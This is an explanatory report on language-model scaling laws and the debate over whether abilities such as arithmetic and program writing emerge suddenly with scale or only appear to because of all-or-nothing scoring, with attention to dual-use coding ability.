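# Sudden jumps in AI ability as models grow: software writing, dual use and how governments can track them

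## Model size, training compute and general ability

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and by adding one fragment after another it can produce an essay or a working piece of software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2020, developers have used far more computing power for each generation, and average performance has risen fairly smoothly. Some abilities, though, seem to be missing from one model and present in the next, which may be only a little larger. The most consequential of these is the ability to write and debug software, because the same skill can be used to attack software and to build better AI.

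### Parameters, training data and loss

A model consists of a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. The parameters start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct continuation of a text more probable. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, developers choose the learning procedure but do not specify how the finished network should reach a result. They find out what a new model can do by testing it after training.

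The training data are mostly ordinary text and computer code. Software first splits the data into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers measure the amount of data by counting the tokens.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting text, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty for that token is −ln p, and the loss is the average penalty over a large body of text. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. Loss cannot reach zero because no person or model could always guess the next word of a text.

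### Training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. It is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, and has nothing to do with speed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an estimate that is still standard:

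training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13), the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 80 times as much. Several governments have written compute thresholds into law, which are amounts of training compute above which extra duties apply.

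Size and training compute are easy to confuse, but models of similar size can differ widely in training compute. The table gives the estimate for the worked example and for four well-known models, whose sizes and token counts come from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
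|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Worked example | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 100 | 6.0 × 10^24 |

Meta's Llama 3 8B is 35 times smaller than DeepMind's Gopher but took more computation to train. The short formula gives only a rough estimate of that computation. For Gopher, its result is about an eighth below the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The formula also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each layer holds many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, only the parameters active for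 a given token count, and they may be a small fraction of the total.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as size, data and training compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with compute C divided well between size and data, the loss L followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a reduction of about 3.4%. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million (2^20) times the compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and researchers have since found similar curves for images, video and mathematics. Why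 loss should follow a power law is still unclear, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges.

It was harder to work out how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 and Gopher fit that advice. Two years after Kaplan's paper, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the way the earlier experiments shrank the adjustments to the parameters on the same schedule in every run, which put short runs at a disadvantage. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times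 the tokens, and it clearly outperformed Gopher.

Their formula also has a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the data from a published graph and found that the original fit was wrong, mainly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected fit has E ≈ 1.82, α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37, and it supports the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

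Because of the floor, the figure of 3.4% per doubling of compute is, if anything, too high for a large modern model. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, doubling compute, split equally between size and data, lowers the loss by about 3.3% under the corrected formula, almost the same as under the older law. For the worked example of 100 billion parameters, the same doubling lowers the loss by only about 0.65%, because nearly all of the remaining loss is floor. The part above the floor shrinks by between 11 and 12% in both cases. The second calculation is only a rough guide, because it extends the formula well past the models it was based on, which had at most about 16 billion parameters.

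### General ability as a continuum

Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss, so researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. One of the best known, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing yields 25%, and human experts average about 90%.

Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection, it did worse on only four of 62 tasks. The difference in loss behind these results was small, about 1.3% by the corrected formula. The measured gap on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was nearer 4%, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have seen some of the test text in training because it was trained on so much more data.

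So a model that was slightly better at predicting text was also better at law, astronomy and reading comprehension. This is probably because predicting text draws on many different abilities. The token after "37 + 45 =" depends on a sum, the last line of a program depends on what the earlier lines do, and the end of a legal argument depends on its premises. Training lowers the average error over all such passages, and it is hard to lower that average much by improving on only one kind. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, use the term "smooth general capability scaling" for this pattern, in which loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale and lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks.

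*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities, even when they differ in size or design. But the paper also cites an earlier result in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Average performance changes smoothly with loss, while individual tasks scatter around that average, some of them widely. General ability in this sense is a continuum, with no value of the loss at which a model turns from incapable into capable.

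Measuring a position on that continuum over several years is difficult because benchmarks become saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum, and it can then hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. In 2022, Chinchilla already scored more than 90% in four MMLU subjects, which left any successor fewer than ten percentage points to gain in each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into a single score.

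### Post-training, agents and where the compute goes

The formulas above describe pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. This works especially well where a computer can check the result, for instance by running a program against its tests. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

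An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools. It might edit a file, run the code, read the error message and try again. Ordinary software called a harness passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Because agents work through long tasks, researchers often describe them by their time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes tasks of that length with a 50% success rate.

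Because of these developments, companies no longer follow the 2020 and 2022 prescriptions for spending compute. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users does better to train a small model on much more data than the rule recommends, which is why Meta trained Llama 3 8B on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

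Post-training has also taken a growing share of the compute budget. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes to the company's focus on scaling post-training. It is still unclear how far this shift should go. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of compute at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that pre-training should still get the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result is strong evidence about models a thousand times larger.

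The final training run uses a smaller share of a developer's compute than it appears to from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Most of its 2024 research and development compute went to experiments.

The training compute of leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, this growth alone would lower the loss by about 8% a year. The same page shows that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

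### When an ability seems to appear suddenly

An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Researchers were already using the word in roughly this way in 2021, and a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues became the most cited work on the subject. The short definition in that paper covers only the ability's absence in smaller models and presence in larger ones, but CSET points out that the idea became important because of suddenness and unpredictability. A jump is more broadly any rise in a measured ability, whether from a new training method or another cause, that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend for the same increase in size or time.

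Sudden jumps cause most concern when an ability has dual use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm. Software has many vulnerabilities, or security flaws. A program might accept a longer input than it has room for and overwrite its own memory. The same careful reading of the code can lead someone to repair the flaw or to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. If this ability appears without warning in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

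Doubling compute changes the loss by 3% or less, so why might a slightly larger model do something its predecessor could not? Ganguli et al. and Wei et al. proposed in 2022 that some abilities do appear abruptly, since the loss averages so many predictions that a single skill can change quickly while the average barely moves. Other researchers attribute most jumps to scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden. A third explanation is that new training methods, especially in post-training, account for more of the large gains than extra parameters do.

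## The view that abilities can appear abruptly as models grow

In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that developers can predict a large model's loss before training it, but not which specific things the model will be able to do. Predictable loss makes large models a fairly safe investment, so companies keep building them. Their unpredictable abilities make it hard to know in advance what effects they will have.

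Their explanation is that any one task is only a tiny part of what the loss averages over. Suppose one token in a million depends on adding three-digit numbers, and a larger model gives the right digits a probability of 90% while a smaller one gives them 0.7%. The loss on those tokens falls from about 5 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

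Jumps are compatible with a smooth loss curve, but that doesn't prove they happen. A small slice could also improve slowly, so the case for jumps depends heavily on the examples.

### Three early examples

The first example was arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. The second was the exam benchmark MMLU. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than guessing, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. These gains are large, but they come from large increases in size, thirteenfold between the last two GPT-3 models and more than fortyfold for Gopher.

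The third example, writing programs, is the original case of a slightly larger model being much better at code. The share of a Google model's programs that solved the given problem barely changed as the model grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then rose from 6% to 13% when it grew to 138 billion.

The data came from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, who had paid people to write 974 short exercises for beginners in the programming language Python. Half of the model solutions were no more than five lines long. For each of 500 test problems, a model wrote 80 programs, and a computer ran each of them against three checks. The share of problems that a model solved at least once rose steadily, in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, and reached about 60%. The share of all programs that were correct rose less regularly,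 and this was the measure in the Anthropic paper. Austin and colleagues also gave both measures for a set of 100 problems:

| Parameters | Problems solved at least once in 80 attempts | Correct programs among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 4.5% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 8.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 20.8% |

Making the model more than eight times larger did not quite double the share of correct programs, but the next doubling in size multiplied it by 2.6. The pattern was almost the same after the researchers rewrote the unclear problems, so bad wording doesn't explain it. Still, each row describes a single model, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. The largest model's share of correct programs on the full test was 10.2% with no worked examples in the prompt and 16.8% with three. That difference is nearly as large as the jump from 6% to 13%.

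Ganguli and colleagues had the impression, which they called anecdotal, that abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. They asked for a systematic study.

### A catalogue of emergent abilities

Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) collected examples from many research groups. The paper traced the idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Performance on an emergent ability stays close to chance up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance. The paper's catalogue has 23 entries, one of which covers many tasks from BIG-bench. The table gives a selection, with the smallest model that showed each ability.

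| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving math word problems with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
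| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The compute in the last row is about 28,000 times that in the first, so models don't become capable in general at any one size. More than half of the entries in the full list are techniques that help only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning gave better answers than asking for the answer directly, but only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, though another group soon made it work in small models of a different design. A developer who tried such a technique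 only on small models might well have given up on it.

The Word in Context test is probably the best evidence in the catalogue that a model's failure at one size does little to predict how a larger one will perform. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its one-directional design was the problem and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, and its performance rose clearly above chance when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues therefore thought future jumps might come on the dozens of BIG-bench tasks that no model could yet do.

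They did not think an ability had a fixed critical scale, since better training data can lower it. They also considered the objection that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress, and found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss improved at model sizes where the score was still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among given answers.

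If the critical size varies with the data, loss may be a better measure than size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and math word problems in the two languages, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a measure with no cutoff between right and wrong, also began to rise at that point. These results are good evidence that extrapolating from weaker models can fail, but weaker evidence that abilities appear abruptly, because scores climbed gradually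 once they started to improve.

### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

A theory from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tries to explain the smooth loss and the jumps together. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made three assumptions:

1. Predicting text depends on a large number of separate skills and facts, called quanta, and a model has either learned a given one or it hasn't.
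2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law.

If we number the quanta from the most to the least used, the third assumption says that the share of tokens that depend on quantum k is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose the average loss on the tokens that need a quantum is b before the model learns it and a lower value, a, afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

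L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ a + constant × n^−α

This is a power law with a floor, like the scaling laws that researchers had measured. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, so the loss follows the same power law in size.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open-weight models of different sizes. With that value, doubling a model's size lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 5.6%, and the thousandth quantum matters for only about one token in 22,000. A test that depends on that quantum alone would go from failure to success while the overall loss hardly changed. The theory also suggests that a task will improve suddenly if it needs one quantum, or several that are close together in the order of learning, and gradually if its quanta are spread widely along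 that order.

To check that the mechanism could work, they built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network received 100 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to work out whether three particular bits added up to an odd or an even number. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. As the networks and the amount of data grew, the total loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally starting with the common subtasks. However, the choice of task made this result likely because it left hardly any room for partial progress. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help, since the third can still change the answer.

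The evidence from real language models is much less clear. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They interpreted this as a sign that most predictions draw on many quanta, but almost any smooth curve could be a sum of enough small steps. They acknowledged that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual. Even the sharp drops could be due to chance, because the researchers had only one model of each size. They suggested training several at each size from different random starting points.

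### What changes inside a model when an ability appears

Researchers have since looked inside the models for the steps. Today's language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and passes along information from them in proportion to the weights. The pattern of weights is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

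One well-studied ability is continuing a repeated sequence. After "A B C A B", the next item should be C. One attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A second head can then find the item that followed B last time, which is C, and copy it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues watched this pair form. The pair appeared within a short part of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the models suddenly became better at using earlier text. When the researchers built the first head's contribution into the design, models with a single layer acquired an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The pair therefore probably caused the improvement rather than just appearing at the same time.

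In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University extended this to more tasks and many more training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The ten models differed in their random starting parameters, and copies of each were saved throughout training. The researchers tested four simple abilities, including copying a string of digits, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

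To avoid all-or-nothing scoring, they tracked the probability the model gave the correct next token. That probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so gradual progress would show up as a gradual rise. In the runs they plotted, it stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

They then inserted the attention patterns from the copy just after the jump into the copy just before it, without changing the earlier copy's parameters. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads gave the earlier copy most of the improvement. So the rest of the network could already do the task but lacked the right pattern of attention.

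Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why such patterns take so long to form. In one, a small transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on the sum of three of the first 16. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply whenever the attention heads settled on the right three bits for one of the outputs. When the researchers pushed the attention toward the right bits from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 bits and no such help, it learned almost none of the versions they tried within 10,000 training steps. Adding attention heads helped, probably because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. That may be one reason larger models tend to acquire abilities earlier.

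This is the most direct evidence so far that some jumps are more than an effect of scoring, but it comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters and from skills far simpler than debugging a program. Baherwani and colleagues also tested mostly one prompt per ability, and found that performance on different prompts for the same ability jumped at different points in training. The average score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions could therefore rise gradually even if the model's answer to each question went from wrong to right in one step.

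### Chance between training runs

The jumps in that study happened during the training of one model, whereas the original claim was about finished models of different sizes. The two are connected because chance affects whether a model of a given size learns a skill during training. Some of the smallest models never learned to copy a string of digits, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it.

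An earlier study found the same pattern with many more runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that did fairly well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose gradually. No models succeeded below a certain size, which was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

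Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they see only one of the possible outcomes. If the chance of learning some ability is 40% at one size and 70% at the next, there is a 42% chance that the smaller model will lack it and the larger one will have it. That would look like a jump, even though the underlying odds changed much less. There is also a 12% chance of the reverse, in which the larger model seems to have lost an ability. The jump in the first case is real, in that one model can do the task and the other can't, but the size at which it happens is partly due to chance.

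Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in practical language models. They took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced their final layers with random numbers 80 times and retrained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When a tenth of the text was MMLU questions, some of the smaller models scored close to zero and the rest scored 25% or more, while all the larger ones did about as well as guessing or better. The split also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. But the models near zero had not learned how to answer a multiple-choice question, so the jump was mainly in handling the format and much less in knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects.

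Nobody can repeat this experiment with the largest models, because a single training run costs about $500 million in computing, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Their *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, accepts that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. It says researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and that it's too early to know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already described a debate over whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly. As its example of a leap, the 2026 report describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement owes at least as much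 to a new technique as to larger models.

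## The view that most jumps come from how ability is scored

Most early examples of jumps came from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. A model that gets one digit of a long sum wrong scores zero, just like a model that writes nonsense. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

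### How steady progress can look like a cliff

Suppose a program needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the whole program works with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps out of 20 | Chance that the whole program works | Number of steps the model can complete half the time |
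|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 69 |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while the chance of a working program rises about 70-fold. Someone who only runs the program would see the model go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, even though someone who marks each step would see it go from decent to very good.

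The last column comes from solving p^n = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to warn against judging models by short tasks. An improvement from 95% to 99% accuracy per step lets a model finish tasks about five times as long, though it looks minor on a test of single steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues connected this arithmetic to scaling laws. They assumed that the loss per token on a given task falls as a power law in the model's size, N:

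ℓ(N) = (c / N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. Since the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting a token right is e^(−ℓ). For an answer of K tokens, this gives two very different measures of the same model:

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ e^(−K × ℓ(N))

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ K × (1 − e^(−ℓ(N)))

The second measure improves gradually. Under the first measure, the success rate rises to its square root each time the loss per token halves. If the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.05, the chance of a perfect 20-token answer rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 13.5% and 37%.

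GPT-3's results on three-digit addition allow a rough check. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right. If the loss on these sums fell in inverse proportion to model size (a = 1), a model half as large would get about 0.6% right and the full model about 83%. The measured results were under 1% and 80%, so steady improvement on each digit is enough to produce this jump, though with so few models, other curves would fit too. Setting a = 1 also assumes much faster improvement than scaling laws give for the overall loss, so the formula explains the shape of the curve but not why arithmetic improved so quickly.

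The formula fits the beginners' Python exercises less well. Judging by the measured success rates, the loss on a whole program fell by 19% as the model grew from 8 to 68 billion parameters, then by 38% when its size doubled. Under a single power law, the doubling would have produced the smaller drop. This is only weak evidence of a real change in skill, because there was one model of each size and the success rates average over easy and hard problems.

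### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on the longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

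They also wrote more test questions, because a short test can't distinguish a model that is rarely right from one that never is. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. On the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

A serious weakness of these results is that the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the four data points can't rule out a jump in between. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) add that the graph for the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look undramatic. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an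 answer of 2,724 needs only one digit corrected even though it is off by 7,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench that Wei had labeled by hand. Jumps appeared under only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two of these accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One of the two requires the output to match the correct text exactly. The other gives full credit for a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and otherwise none. Many BIG-bench tasks have several metrics, so the lack of jumps under the others supports the scoring explanation. But finding a jump under an all-or-nothing score doesn't prove that the score caused it.

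An automatic screen gave a similar result, finding possible jumps under at most five metrics. It divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next, and flagged ratios above 100. Berti and colleagues object that this cutoff was too strict. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of only 8.5.

The researchers could rescore actual outputs from Google's LaMDA models because BIG-bench had published those outputs. Some tasks showed apparent jumps in multiple-choice accuracy, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score instead, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

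Du and colleagues gave a good reason to doubt this result. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on option A of a four-option question. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75 without it knowing anything more about the questions. Smooth improvement down to 0.75 may therefore come from more even guessing rather than new ability. Du and colleagues suspected that the LaMDA scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks in the published graph, and the improvement on those tasks would still count as a jump.

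In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden jumps in models that process images, where they knew of none. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar curve for models that recognize handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a model identified every character in a short sequence. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

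Chance could produce other apparent jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives a million), and some would probably look like jumps even if no real jumps existed.

### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In 2023, Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 catalogue, replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One of his examples is a BIG-bench task in which models write words in the phonetic alphabet. The loss on this task, a continuous measure, bends sharply away from its earlier trend. Berti and colleagues also list a modified form of arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, and translation from French to English as tasks where scores jump even when answers get partial credit.

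The translation example is the weakest of these. Its metric, BLEU, gives partial credit for sequences of up to four words that match a reference translation, but the score can still change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word translation because there is no four-word sequence to match.

Later experiments provide better evidence. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them, and a similar change happened as models grew. Both changes also appeared in the loss. Gu and colleagues think this happens because a model has limited capacity and uses it to learn whatever lowers the loss most, so rare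 facts aren't worth storing until the model is large enough.

Zhao and colleagues checked their addition experiments using the highest loss on any single digit of the answer, which changes smoothly if the loss on each digit does. Their models still fell into separate groups of successes and failures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token rise sharply when attention patterns formed. But all three studies used small models.

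Scores look much smoother across large collections of models. Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition, though some curves dipped or leveled off. This is good evidence that benchmark averages rarely jump across the field as a whole, but weaker evidence about a single developer's next model, because pooling models with different training data would blur jumps that happen at different sizes.

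Averaging over questions can also have the opposite effect and delay visible progress. According to the survey, Wu and Lo sorted test questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns canceled out for a while, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving, then climbed.

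### A jump in skill and a jump in usefulness

Wei's main reply was that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. Similarly, a program with one wrong step may not run at all, and an exploit that gets 19 of its 20 steps right may do nothing.

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once that height approaches one meter.

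A jump can be in skill or in usefulness. In a jump in skill, the model gets much better at the underlying steps of a task over a small increase in size. In a jump in usefulness, the model improves at those steps gradually, but the finished product starts to work. The critics' arithmetic is a reason to doubt many claimed jumps in skill, but also to expect jumps in usefulness on long tasks. A government worried about cyberattacks has to care about both, because a working exploit does the same harm whether the attacker's model improved suddenly or gradually.

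Repeated attempts make a model useful at a lower level of skill, though the rise in success is still steep. Suppose a user can test each program automatically and make ten independent attempts. If the model gets 80% of steps right, the chance of at least one working 20-step program is about 11%. That chance rises to 73% if the model gets 90% of steps right, and to 99% if it gets 95% right. The p^20 formula also assumes that every mistake is final, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that can find and repair their own errors.

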